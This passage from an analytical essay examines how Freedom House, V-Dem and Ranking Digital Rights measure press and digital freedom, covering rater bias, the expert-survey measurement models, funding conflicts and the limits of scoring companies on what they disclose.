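This method gives Freedom House fewer independent opinions than RSF, which has ten or so respondents per country. An analyst first proposes a score, and everyone else reacts to it, probably with last year's score in mind. Ten people who discuss a draft until they agree can correct its factual errors, but they don't supply ten separate estimates, and their agreement doesn't measure how sure anyone should be of the score. Freedom House publishes only the agreed score, so an outsider can't tell a 3 that everybody supported from a 3 that came out of a long argument between 2 and 4, and can't calculate a standard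 error for either.

Besides starting from the previous year's score, Freedom House gave large proposed changes to a press score extra scrutiny, according to its *Survey Methodology* (2008). This would probably have prevented jumps like Bhutan's in RSF's ranking. Slow decline is harder to catch this way, but Freedom House does sometimes lower a score for it. For example, it lowered the US score for free expression, citing a rise in threats over several years.

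Freedom House is more open than RSF about who its raters are. Its *Acknowledgements* (2026) names nearly 90 of the analysts and 20 of the advisers, most with their employers, though not the countries they scored. One of the advisers is Catherine Putz, who complained about headlines on RSF's 2022 ranking. A critic can use the list to check whether those named all come from the same few institutions. Many work at American or British universities, but the list also includes researchers in Malawi, Brazil, Colombia and Montenegro.

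### Counting practice as well as law

Freedom House gives practice more weight than law, writing in its *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025) that "greater emphasis is placed on implementation". It also aims to assess the freedom people actually have, whoever restricts it, so a country can lose points because of insurgents or criminal gangs as well as its government.

The first question in the old press index, worth up to 6 points, asked whether the constitution or other basic laws protected press freedom and whether the authorities enforced them. Only one of its seven sub-questions was about the wording of the constitution. The other six were about conduct, such as whether senior judges supported these rights, whether political leaders were hostile to the press, and whether people who attacked journalists went unpunished.

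Suppose one country has an excellent constitution that its courts ignore, and another has no written guarantee but leaves its journalists alone. Freedom House's rule implies that the second country should score higher, but the analyst has to decide whether the difference should be one point or four. The six points aren't divided between law and practice, so two countries could both get 3 points for opposite reasons.

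Outsiders therefore have to rely on the written report to see how the analyst weighed law and practice. The report on the United States is quite helpful here. It describes some of the strongest constitutional protections for the press in the world, then pressure from regulators, lawsuits by the president, concentrated ownership and the loss of local newspapers. A reader can infer that the country got most of its points for its laws and lost one for practice, but not which of these problems lost it the point, or how much worse they would have to get for it to lose another.

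Many country reports lack even this much. Freedom House shortened many of its reports in the 2025 and 2026 editions to save money, and some now list only the year's key developments. Readers of those reports get 25 marks and very little of the reasoning. Separate marks for law and practice would help, and they would take little extra work, since analysts must already consider both.

### Evidence that raters have habits of their own

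The best-known statistical criticism of these scores comes from Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*. They studied eight measures of democracy by three raters between 1972 and 1988. Raymond Gastil, who designed Freedom in the World, supplied two, on political rights and civil liberties. Leonard Sussman, also at Freedom House, supplied two on the freedom of print and broadcast media. The other four came from Arthur Banks's archive of political data, which had no connection with Freedom House. Bollen and Paxton treated every rating as the sum of three parts:

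rating = λL + κM + δ

L is the country's real level of political liberty or democratic rule. M is the rater's systematic error, and δ is random error. The coefficients λ and κ measure how strongly L and M affect the rating.

Nobody observes L or M directly, but comparing several measures from several raters can separate them. If all of Gastil's marks for a country are higher than the other raters' marks would predict, the excess probably comes from Gastil, not the country. The study needed at least two measures from each rater because, with only one, a systematic error would look the same as a random one.

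Bollen and Paxton found clear evidence of such errors across the 17 years, and the errors were related to characteristics of the countries. Systematic error matters more than random error because it can look like reliability. A rater who lets a country's main religion influence his ratings will do so every year, so his scores will be consistent. Bollen and Paxton also reported that Gastil's and Sussman's errors tended to go together, and pointed out that the two men could discuss their ratings with each other. Agreement between Freedom House's two indices is therefore weak evidence that either was right.

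In Freedom House's defence, this evidence concerns a process it no longer uses. Gastil produced Freedom in the World until 1989, when a team of analysts took over. Today's outside analysts and review meetings should dilute any one person's habits, though they can't remove a habit that most of the participants share.

*Method Factors in Democracy Indicators* (Elff and Ziaja, 2018) repeated the exercise on newer data. It compared 23 measures from Freedom House, V-Dem, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Polity, an academic dataset on political regimes, mostly for 2006 to 2014. All four sources had errors, and the largest were in some of Polity's measures. Replacing Gastil with a team therefore didn't solve the problem, but Freedom House isn't unusually bad either. The errors were strongest in year-to-year changes, while the sources agreed much better on a country's long-term average. So a drop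 of a point or two in one year's Freedom in the World is less reliable than a large gap between two countries that has lasted a decade.

### Whether friends of the United States score higher

Nils Steiner tested whether Freedom House favours American allies. He compared its scores with those of several other democracy indices and checked whether the differences were related to a country's ties with the United States, using measures such as how similar the two countries' alliances were. If Freedom House were merely stricter or more lenient than the other indices, the differences should be unrelated to those ties.

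For the years before 1988, Steiner found strong and consistent evidence that countries with closer ties got better scores than the other indices would predict. From 1989 the results were less consistent but still suggested some bias. Most of the later data stop in 2000, and he warned against applying the result to recent editions.

One possible explanation is that Freedom House may have been right and the other indices wrong. If the United States prefers democratic partners, a more accurate index will give those partners higher scores than a less accurate one. Steiner thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, because the pattern appeared with several comparison indices and several measures of American ties. He took more seriously the objection that some of the comparison indices sorted countries into only three types of regime, so part of the difference could reflect real variation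 that those indices missed. He also used finer indices, but didn't claim to have ruled this problem out.

The weaker result after 1989 doesn't rule out that Freedom House favoured US allies. Steiner's measure of alliances placed Saudi Arabia and Kuwait among the countries least similar to the United States in 2000, although he noted that some such countries could count as its strategic allies. Misclassifying allies in this way would make any real favouritism harder to detect.

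According to Almendron's *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, countries aligned with American foreign policy tend to do better in Freedom House's ratings than in Polity's, and Freedom House's ratings reflect the ideology of a powerful state. If this is bias, it could come from analysts who share American officials' idea of democracy, without anyone instructing them. Freedom House vets its analysts for political bias and asks them to tie any change of score to events. These safeguards are useful against an analyst with a grudge, but less so against assumptions that analysts share with the people vetting them.

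### Ideology in the questions

Other critics object to the questions themselves. The political scientist Diego Giannone has argued that Freedom House's checklist reflects a neoliberal idea of freedom, centered on private property and free markets. The old press index gives this some support, since a country could lose up to 6 points for state ownership of the media but only 3 for ownership concentrated in a few hands. Freedom in the World also has a question on property and private business.

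But the same lists contain many questions that a committed free-marketeer would leave out. Freedom in the World includes questions about trade unions, exploitation by employers, and monopolies that limit people's opportunities, and the press index took off points when private advertisers pressured editors. The question on state ownership also covered whether public media had editorial independence, so a country with a large public broadcaster didn't necessarily lose all 6 points.

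The Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, makes the complaint from the right in *Freedom House Turns Partisan*. It examined Freedom House's reports on the United States, Britain, Israel, Denmark and Poland, and alleged a consistent bias against mainstream conservative parties. It argued that Freedom House treats disputed policies on immigration, labour, criminal justice and abortion as questions of human rights.

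The complaint has some basis in the latest American report, which discusses state bans on abortion and laws on transgender people under personal freedoms. The topics on Heritage's list mostly fall under five questions, on trade unions, due process, physical force, equal treatment and personal freedoms, and the United States lost 6 points on them altogether. Full marks on all five would have raised the American score from 81 to 87. That would change comparisons with other democracies, but the country is well inside the Free category at either score. The 6 points are also an upper limit on the effect of the disputed topics, because the five questions cover uncontroversial failings too, such as deaths in custody.

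Freedom House answers charges of Western bias by pointing out that its standards come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. This is a fair answer to a government that endorses the declaration and jails reporters anyway, but it doesn't settle how many questions each right should get or which laws violate that right. Freedom House also openly assumes that liberal democracy is the best route to freedom, and a reader who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the total score.

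### Washington's money

Freedom House rates the United States and depends heavily on American government funding. Its *Financial Statements* (2026) show $64.1 million in these grants in the year to June 2025, or 91 per cent of its revenue, down from $80.0 million the year before. Most of this money pays for work unrelated to scores, such as emergency help for activists. Research and publications made up about 5.5 per cent of spending.

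Freedom House says it used no government money for Freedom in the World, but losing government money for its other work still affected the report. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and Freedom House eventually lost more than 80 per cent of its programmes and laid off a large part of its staff. It stopped producing Nations in Transit, its yearly study of democracy in Central and Eastern Europe and Eurasia. It also moved general funds away from Freedom in the World to cover other costs, and some of the staff it laid off had worked on the report. As a result, many of the country reports are shorter.

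Freedom House doesn't appear to flatter its funder in its scores. It gave the United States 84 in the 2025 edition, which covered a year when it was still receiving the grants, and 81 after they had mostly stopped. The second score is harder to interpret, because an organisation that has just lost most of its programmes might have a reason to be harsh as well as less reason to be kind. Its published explanations for the three cuts to the score are the best protection against suspicions of bias in either direction, since readers can check whether the events took place. None of this addresses Steiner's question about American allies.

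Google and Meta are among the donors to the 2026 edition. That creates only a remote conflict of interest in an index of countries, but an index of AI developers with the same donors would take money from two of the companies it scored.

### Why agreement with RSF proves little

Lee Becker, Tudor Vlad and Nancy Nusser compared press-freedom ratings in 2007 and found that Freedom House's and RSF's largely agreed. Because the two organisations use different methods, their agreement seems a good reason to trust both. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

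A high worldwide correlation between two indices is easy to get. In an invented example, five countries score between 88 and 92 and five score between 8 and 12. If a second index reverses the order within each group, the two indices disagree about every comparison between similar countries, yet their correlation is above 0.99. Almost anyone can tell Finland from North Korea, but readers argue about countries that are close together, and a worldwide correlation helps very little with those comparisons.

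Shared errors are a deeper problem. The next table compares two invented situations. Its first three rows give variances (squared standard deviations). The real differences between countries have a variance of 1 in both situations.

| | No shared errors | Some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between countries | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Errors both indices make | 0 | 0.60 |
| Errors each index makes alone | 0.25 | 0.40 |
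| Correlation between the two indices | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of each index with the truth | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The indices agree equally well in both columns, but they are much less accurate in the right-hand one. Someone who sees only the two sets of scores can't tell which situation applies.

Freedom House and RSF could easily make the same errors. In 2008 Freedom House said that it relied on alerts from IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups, and that IFEX members reviewed many of its key country reports. RSF surveys journalists and human rights workers, who are likely to read the same alerts or even write them. If IFEX members overlook attacks in a remote province, both indices will probably miss them too.

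The indices can also agree because they share a rule. Freedom House and RSF both count an attack against the territory where it happens, even when a foreign army is responsible, so they would agree even if that rule were a mistake.

Agreement between two indices is more useful when their methods have different weaknesses. Freedom House, which didn't change its method in 2022 as RSF did, also finds that media freedom is among the rights that have suffered most over the past two decades. This makes it less likely that RSF's new questionnaire created the decline, but it can't rule out that both organisations' experts have become gloomier. Outsiders can also follow Freedom House's media question only from the 2013 edition. A random survey asking working journalists how often somebody had threatened them or stopped a story would be a more independent check on both indices.

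## V-Dem: measuring how far experts disagree

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys experts as RSF does, but it also publishes how far they disagree. Its yearly dataset puts an interval around each estimate based on expert ratings. Anyone can get the individual ratings and a reliability score for each expert from V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026), whereas RSF withholds its respondents' answers.

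V-Dem surveys experts about democracy in general, including the media. One media question is about government censorship, and another is about whether powerful people harass journalists. Our World in Data's *Journalist harassment (central estimate)* (2026) has estimates for the harassment question from 1789 to 2025. Experts answer it on a scale from 0, if no journalist dares to offend powerful people, to 4, if nobody harasses journalists for doing their work. A country whose journalists are silent out of fear therefore doesn't get full marks, though it can in RSF's count of attacks.

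*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 experts have contributed to V-Dem, three-quarters of whom have doctorates. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per country on each topic, and recruited 5.1 on average for the 2026 edition. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials.

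V-Dem's experts work alone, without review meetings like Freedom House's, so the spread between their ratings shows how far they disagree. Like RSF, V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret to protect them, but it also does so to stop governments from lobbying them. It still publishes their ratings under anonymous codes, which RSF could do too, at least in countries where enough people reply.

### From an answer to an estimate

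An expert who answers 3 on harassment has formed an impression of the country and then matched it to one of five descriptions. Experts can differ at either step. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, treat the two steps separately. The first is:

impression = z + e

Here z is the country's real level of freedom from harassment in that year, on a continuous scale where higher is better and 0 is roughly the average. The expert's error is e, and its typical size is σ, which is small for a reliable expert.

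For the second step, each expert has four personal thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, which divide the scale into five answers. The expert answers 3 if the impression falls between τ₃ and τ₄. Strict experts have higher thresholds, so a country has to do better to get the same answer from them. The probability that an expert gives answer k is:

Pr(k) = F((τₖ₊₁ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ − z) / σ)

F(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x. Answer 0 has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0. Answer 4 has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1.

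Suppose a lenient expert and a strict expert, both with a σ of 0.5, rate a country whose real level is 0.5. The lenient expert's thresholds are −1.5, −0.7, 0.1 and 1.3. The strict expert's are each 0.8 higher, at −0.7, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.1. The lenient expert's probability of answering 3 is F(1.6) − F(−0.8) = 0.945 − 0.212 = 0.733. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

| Answer | Lenient expert | Strict expert |
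|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | **58%** |
| 3 | **73%** | 21% |
| 4 | 5% | under 1% |

The lenient expert will probably answer 3 and the strict one 2. Given their thresholds, the lenient expert's 3 means a level between 0.1 and 1.3, and the strict expert's 2 means a level between 0.1 and 0.9, so the two answers are compatible.

An expert's reliability also affects their answers. An expert with the lenient thresholds but a σ of 2 would answer 3 in only 23 per cent of cases and 0 in 16 per cent. The model gives such an expert's answers less weight.

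Nobody knows the levels, thresholds or errors beforehand, so the model estimates them together from the pattern of answers. If one expert regularly rates a country a step below four colleagues who rate it over the same years, the model mostly attributes the gap to higher thresholds. If the expert's ratings vary unpredictably above and below the others', the model estimates a larger σ for that expert.

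Reliability here means agreement with other experts. An expert who alone knows about a secret censorship order may therefore appear unreliable, and the model will then give that expert's ratings less weight even though the expert is better informed.

Experts could also look more reliable than they are if each year of unchanged answers counted as separate evidence. Many northern European countries, for example, have had top marks from every expert since the Second World War. V-Dem therefore treats any period in which none of a country's experts changes an answer as one observation.

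### Comparing experts who know different countries

The model can easily compare five experts on Chad with one another, because they all rate the same years. It has much less information for comparing those experts with five experts on Denmark, since most experts rate only one country. If all five experts on Denmark were strict, their answers alone would look the same as those of five lenient experts on a country with more harassment.

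V-Dem's first remedy is bridge coding, which means asking experts to rate a second country over a long period. Coppedge and colleagues report that about 12 per cent of experts have done so. If an expert on Denmark also rates Norway, and marks it lower than the Norwegian experts do, that expert is probably strict about Denmark too. In its model, V-Dem assumes that experts on the same country have fairly similar thresholds, so one expert's bridge coding also provides some information about the others.

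V-Dem used to encourage experts to pick a second country with a very different history from their first, because someone who has only ever answered 4 reveals little about where their lower thresholds are. It now steers them towards countries that few outsiders have rated.

Another 350 experts rated several countries for a single year, usually 2012. At first V-Dem included these ratings in the country scores, and some countries' scores jumped for that year because these experts had different standards. V-Dem now uses the ratings only to estimate thresholds and reliability.

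The second remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented country with no name or date. A vignette on harassment might describe a reporter who gives up her job after threats from a minister's allies, while two colleagues keep covering the same story for years. If one expert rates this case 1 and another rates it 3, the gap can't come from different knowledge of the facts, because both have read the same text. Experts need no local knowledge to rate vignettes, so the method would also work with people who review AI companies.

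V-Dem introduced 116 vignettes on 31 questions in its 2015–16 update, for 599 experts from 94 countries. It has since extended them to nearly every question that experts answer. The vignettes are optional, but the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80 per cent. V-Dem rewrites vignettes when experts disagree about which invented country is better, because those vignettes are of little use for estimating experts' thresholds.

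Even so, Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to correct fully for differences between countries' experts. The model starts from the mean of a country's ratings, weighted by how confident each expert felt, and moves away from it only as far as the other evidence warrants. Where little data links experts across countries, the model relies on that mean.

They also tried starting every country from the world average, but this made the Netherlands' estimate for freedom from political killings fall in 2013–14, even though that was the only period in which all its experts agreed that there were none. Starting from the experts' own ratings solved this problem. But if a poorly linked country has strict experts, much of their strictness remains in its score.

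### Reading the interval

For each country, year and question, the model produces 1,800 plausible values for the real level. V-Dem publishes the middle value as its estimate, with an interval that contains 68 per cent of the 1,800 values. Many readers are used to 95 per cent intervals, which are about twice as wide. If the estimate is 0.5 and the 68 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1.

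Pemstein and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the 68 per cent intervals for two years don't overlap, it is reasonable to believe that something changed. If two such intervals are equally wide and only just touch, and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the higher estimate has about a 92 per cent chance of belonging to the better year. That may be good enough for one comparison, but someone who made a hundred like it would get about eight wrong.

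The intervals are often wide. On the question about political killings, the intervals for the United States and Germany generally cover two of the five possible answers, and Cambodia's often cover three.

More experts would help, but with diminishing returns. If every expert has a σ of 1, the formula in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* gives a remaining standard deviation of 1/√(1 + n) in the estimate, where n is the number of experts.

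| Experts | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.22 |

These figures are a best case because they assume the model has each expert's exact impression. It actually has only each expert's answer from 0 to 4 and an estimate of the thresholds. Doubling the panel from five to ten narrows the interval by about a quarter. With fewer than five experts, the estimate is less certain and more sensitive to one person changing their mind or leaving.

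V-Dem also carries this uncertainty into the broader indices it builds from several questions. Its electoral democracy index has five components, including freedom of expression, each scored from 0 to 1. Half of the index score is a weighted average of the components and the other half is their product. A country that scored 0 on freedom of expression and 1 on everything else would get 0.375, whereas the weighted average alone would give it 0.75. Multiplying the components therefore limits how far well-run elections can make up for a lack of free expression.

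### When the model beats a simple average

The model is much harder to explain than an average, so it should be more accurate to justify its use. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, compared the two on V-Dem data and on simulated data. In the simulations, the researchers set the true levels, so they could see which method came closer. The models did better than averages when experts differed in both reliability and strictness, and they also performed reasonably well when experts didn't differ in these ways.

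In a second set of simulations, reported in *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) found that the average and the model performed about equally well when experts varied little, but the model was better when they varied a lot. Taking the median to limit the influence of an eccentric expert did poorly in most of the situations they simulated. A panel whose members have similar standards and knowledge would therefore lose little by using a plain average.

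Marquardt and Pemstein helped develop V-Dem's model, and a simulation includes only the kinds of error its designers think of. Their results are good evidence that the model can handle strict experts and careless ones, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that all the experts share.

### Have the experts become gloomier?

Shared mistakes matter most for claims about the whole world. According to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026), V-Dem's latest yearly report found that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025, and that democracy for the average person worldwide had fallen back to its 1978 level. Both claims depend on experts having applied the same standards throughout.

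In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Expert-based scores had fallen over the same period. Experts may have grown more pessimistic, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng couldn't rule out a decline that only expert judgement would detect, but said the existing evidence didn't justify claiming one.

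Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators. Little and Meng's indicators included lethal attacks on journalists, but a government can silence a television station without killing anyone by having a friendly businessman buy it. V-Dem researchers replied that whether democracy has declined depends heavily on how one defines and measures it, and that objective indicators also have errors.

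These replies explain how both sets of figures could be right, but they don't show that the experts' standards stayed the same. Expert scores would fall while the objective indicators stayed unchanged if things that are hard to count got worse, but also if the experts became more pessimistic.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to address this problem by using observable facts to predict the expert-based scores. If experts had become gloomier while the facts stayed the same, their recent scores should be lower than the predictions. The predictions also declined, but the decline began later and was milder than in some of the original indices. Part of the recorded decline could therefore reflect experts' growing pessimism, though subtle methods of control that the observable facts miss would produce the same gap.

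Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 people who had rated countries for V-Dem in 2024, about a fifth of that year's experts. They found that 88 per cent thought democracy had declined around the world in the past decade. The survey included an experiment with a preregistered analysis. About half the experts answered a question about the world before rating trends in their own country, and the rest did the reverse. If gloom about the world affects judgements about a single country, the first group should have rated their own country's trends more negatively. As a comparison, the survey also asked about the quality of local restaurants.

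| Trend in the expert's own country (0 = large decline, 1 = large improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about world democracy first made the experts slightly gloomier about restaurants, but had no clear effect on their views of democracy at home. Marquardt and colleagues concluded that, in their own field, experts can judge their country separately from the world. However, the range for democracy includes −0.08, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one on restaurants. The test was also weak, because a question only reminds people of what they already believe. An expert who had spent ten years reading about democratic decline would bring that pessimism to the survey whichever question came first.

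Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings they had given for 2012 and 2023. Experts who were gloomier about the world had recorded worse trends in their own countries. Their opinion of their own country was a better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.16 against 0.09 for their opinion of the world. The gap was smaller, 0.16 against 0.12, on the eight questions the researchers considered most open to bias. Two of those eight are about media bias and the range of views in print and broadcasting.

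To judge the size of the effect, Marquardt and colleagues predicted the ratings that different groups of experts would give, on a scale where −1 is a fall from the best possible answer to the worst. Experts as pessimistic about the world as the real ones would record an average change of −0.03, while experts who were as optimistic as the real ones were pessimistic would record 0.04. They consider this difference minor.

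The correlation looks less minor next to the decline it might explain, because the average change in the real ratings was also −0.03. Experts with neutral views would fall about halfway between the two groups, so if bias explained the whole correlation, they would have recorded almost no average decline. The correlation may well have other causes, since an expert who sees the press at home come under attack may conclude the whole world is getting worse. But the study doesn't show that pessimism is too weak to matter for the global average.

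Pessimism of this size is much too weak to explain large falls in individual countries' scores. A drop of one step on a five-answer question is a change of −0.25, about eight times the average change. Shared pessimism is therefore a serious objection to claims about the state of the world, but a government whose own score has collapsed can't plausibly blame it.

### When an expert's standards change

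The model gives each expert a single set of thresholds for all years. Suppose the lenient expert in the example above becomes as strict as the other over ten years, while the country stays at 0.5. The expert's most likely answer falls from 3 to 2. This gradual change in an expert's standards is called coder drift, and the model cannot distinguish it from a real increase in harassment.

If one of five experts drifts, the other four limit the error, but if all five drift together, their agreement leads the model to estimate a decline with a narrow interval. Giving experts the same vignettes every few years would help to detect this, because the invented countries in them can't have changed.

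V-Dem has direct evidence that experts' standards depend on what they are used to. Its historical experts mainly rate the years before 1900, but both they and the experts on the modern period rated 1900 to 1920. Many of the historical experts gave those years higher marks than the modern experts did, probably because they were comparing them with a harsher century.

Similar differences can appear when new experts replace those who leave. New experts usually rate only the years since 2005, so they may judge a country against its recent past. Since the 2020 edition, V-Dem has also asked new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, and their ratings have been closer to those of long-serving experts than earlier recruits' ratings were. For those earlier recruits, V-Dem adjusts the model's starting point by the average gap between new and long-serving experts in the years both groups rated.

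Recent news may also affect ratings. Among the works that raise concerns about expert bias, Marquardt and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Nils Weidmann on recent events and country indicators. An expert who rates 2025 a few months later may remember that year's arrests but have forgotten similar ones from 2015.

V-Dem screens for sudden jumps in the latest ratings. An algorithm predicts each expert's new answers from their past behaviour and their colleagues' answers, and staff investigate the answers that differ most from the predictions. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen experts in ten years. This screening can catch someone who clicks through the survey carelessly, but not a group of experts who all overreact to the same scandal, because their answers match one another.

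Outsiders can't easily check for such overreactions either. V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their ratings, so a critic can see that an expert lowered a country from 3 to 2 but not which events prompted it. Freedom House at least gives reasons for some of its changes. Seraphine Maerz of the University of Melbourne has proposed using a language model to compile background information with references for each country, year and question, for the experts to verify and rank by importance. Critics could then check that information, but experts who all worked from the same summary might all miss whatever it left out.

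## Ranking Digital Rights: scoring technology companies on published policies

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a research group that scores technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression, gives credit only for what its researchers can find in a company's public documents. The company and its critics can look up the text behind a score, whereas V-Dem's experts can lower a country's rating without recording why. However, a company can score well for promises it doesn't keep.

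### From states to companies

*The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) examines seven rankings published between 2002 and 2020 and finds a gradual shift from judging whole countries to judging companies and individual agencies. RSF, for example, listed only countries in its *Enemies of the Internet* until 2012, then named five countries and five companies in 2013 without explaining how it chose them. The shift makes sense because an internet company can delete a post or hand over a user's messages in dozens of countries, which a country's score captures poorly.

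Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN bureau chief in Beijing and Tokyo, founded RDR in 2013, a year after publishing *Consent of the Networked*, a book about the struggle for freedom online. In *Ranking Digital Rights*, MacKinnon (2014) said she had modelled the project on existing rankings of companies on issues such as conflict minerals and labour practices. The first index, published in November 2015, covered 16 companies. In *Holding the "sovereigns of cyberspace" accountable*, MacKinnon (2015) reported that Google came first with 65 per cent and that nearly half the companies scored below 25 per cent.

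RDR now scores internet platforms and telecoms operators separately. Microsoft scored highest of the 14 platforms in the 2025 edition, with 50 per cent. In the latest edition, from June 2026, Telefónica of Spain scored highest of the 12 telecoms operators, with 57 per cent, and Ooredoo of Qatar came last with 14. RDR became independent in April 2026, after two years inside a larger benchmarking organisation. In *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* (2026), it announced a programme on companies that supply generative AI.

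RDR's funders have included the US State Department, but RDR said in its *Press Release 2022 Big Tech Scorecard* (2022) that it takes no money from the companies it ranks or their competitors.

### From a document to a percentage

Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* describes 58 indicators in three categories. Governance includes senior managers' oversight of human rights and whistleblower programmes. Freedom of expression includes rules for removing content and responses to government censorship demands, and privacy includes what user data a company collects and how it protects that data. Each indicator consists of several narrower questions, called elements. A company gets 100 points on an element for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. Ranking Digital Rights leaves out elements that don't apply and averages the rest.

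The indicator on data breaches, *P15. Data breaches*, has three elements. A company gets credit for clearly disclosing:

1. that it will notify the authorities without undue delay;
2. how it will notify the people affected;
3. what steps it will take to address the impact on users.

"Clearly" means that users can easily find and understand the information. In the 2026 edition, RDR gave the Mexican operator América Móvil partial credit on the first two elements and an overall mark of 33, so the third must have earned nothing:

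(50 + 50 + 0) / 3 ≈ 33

If América Móvil published a full account of how it notifies users of breaches, its mark on this indicator would rise to 50. That would add about 0.3 points to its total score, since the 58 indicators are weighted equally. None of the indicator's three elements covers whether a company has had a breach or told anyone about it, so a company that hid a breach could still get 100.

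One team of researchers collects the documents and proposes marks, and a second team checks them. RDR's staff settle any differences and then compare all the companies on each indicator. Because the same people can read Google's breach policy next to Tencent's, differences in strictness between scorers are less of a problem than they are for V-Dem. RDR then sends each company its provisional results, checks consistency once more and calculates the scores.

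Companies can dispute their scores, but RDR changes a score only if the company can point to a public document. This stops companies from winning points with private assurances. It may also favour companies that reply, since they can point out pages the researchers missed. In 2022 Google and the three Chinese platforms sent no comments.

When a company's policies differ between countries, RDR scores the ones in its home market. This probably inflates the scores of some telecoms companies. RDR's director, Jan Rydzak, said in the press release *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) that these companies are consistently less transparent abroad.

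### Why RDR scores disclosure

Critics objected that the first index covered only what companies disclosed. MacKinnon replied that commitment and disclosure are "baseline requirements" and that holding companies accountable is much harder without them. She agreed that investigating hidden practices was essential, but saw it as work for groups such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. New America, the think tank that then housed the project, said in its launch statement, *Ranking Digital Rights Spotlights Corporate Practices Around Privacy, Freedom of Expression*, that RDR "does not track the implementation of policies", and offered the index as a roadmap for researchers who wanted to do so. RDR also acknowledges in its *Research Lab* that companies may have strong policies, but that this "doesn't mean they always follow them".

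This approach lets outsiders check both the results and RDR's claims about them. RDR said in its press release *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) that, for the third time in a row, no company had scored above 50 per cent. But its *Data Explorer* (2025) gives Twitter 53 for 2020 and 56 for 2022.

Scoring documents is also easier to repeat than surveying people. RDR keeps copies of the policies it scores, so it can rescore old ones. When it refined its criteria for the 2025 edition, it rescored a small number of answers from 2022 and published each company's change in score on a comparable basis. The rescoring shows that RDR's marks still involve judgement, since what counts as full rather than partial disclosure can change even when the document stays the same.

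A company can also tell exactly what would raise its score. América Móvil can see which of three statements it needs to write, whereas a government that does badly on RSF's question about corrupt journalists learns very little about what to change. Lokot and Wijermars compare RDR to a coach as well as a referee, because it suggests specific improvements to the companies it ranks.

A company's disclosure score can change even when its conduct doesn't. *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard* (Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues, 2022) reports that Microsoft lost credit for encrypting Outlook emails because the document describing the practice had become too old. It doesn't report any change to the encryption itself.

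### Twitter before and after its sale

Twitter ranked first on the 2022 scorecard a few months before Elon Musk bought it, which makes it a good test of how much readers can learn from a disclosure score.

| Score, per cent | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 55 | 53 | 56 | 40 |
| Microsoft | 62 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 61 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 57 | 45 | 46 | 47 |

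Twitter first took the lead in 2020, even though its score fell that year. RDR had added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms, and this change in method lowered the scores of Twitter's main rivals much more. Twitter's lead in 2022 therefore depended partly on which topics RDR chose to include.

The 2022 scorecard appeared on 27 April, two days after Twitter accepted Musk's $44 billion offer, and covered policies in force on 1 November 2021. Abrougui and colleagues attributed Twitter's lead to its disclosures on freedom of expression. It had detailed content policies and published more data than any other platform about how it enforced them. But it disclosed nothing about assessing the human rights risks of its targeted advertising or its policy enforcement. RDR called Twitter "the best of the worst" and warned that the sale might threaten its progress.

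Musk took over that October. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) reports that the company eliminated its human rights team, removed many of the transparency reports it had published since 2011, and complied with a larger share of government demands. It also suspended its transparency reporting during 2022 and 2023. X fell to seventh place in the 2025 edition. Its score on comparable questions dropped by 14.6 points, which RDR calls the largest decline in the index's history.

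The 2022 score may well have summarized Twitter's documents accurately, but it was a poor guide to how users would fare a year later, because Twitter's protections depended on staff and managers whom a new owner could dismiss. RDR also didn't score the platforms again until April 2025, so Twitter's most recent score remained 56 for two and a half years after the sale. More frequent scoring would have fixed that delay without changing what RDR measures.

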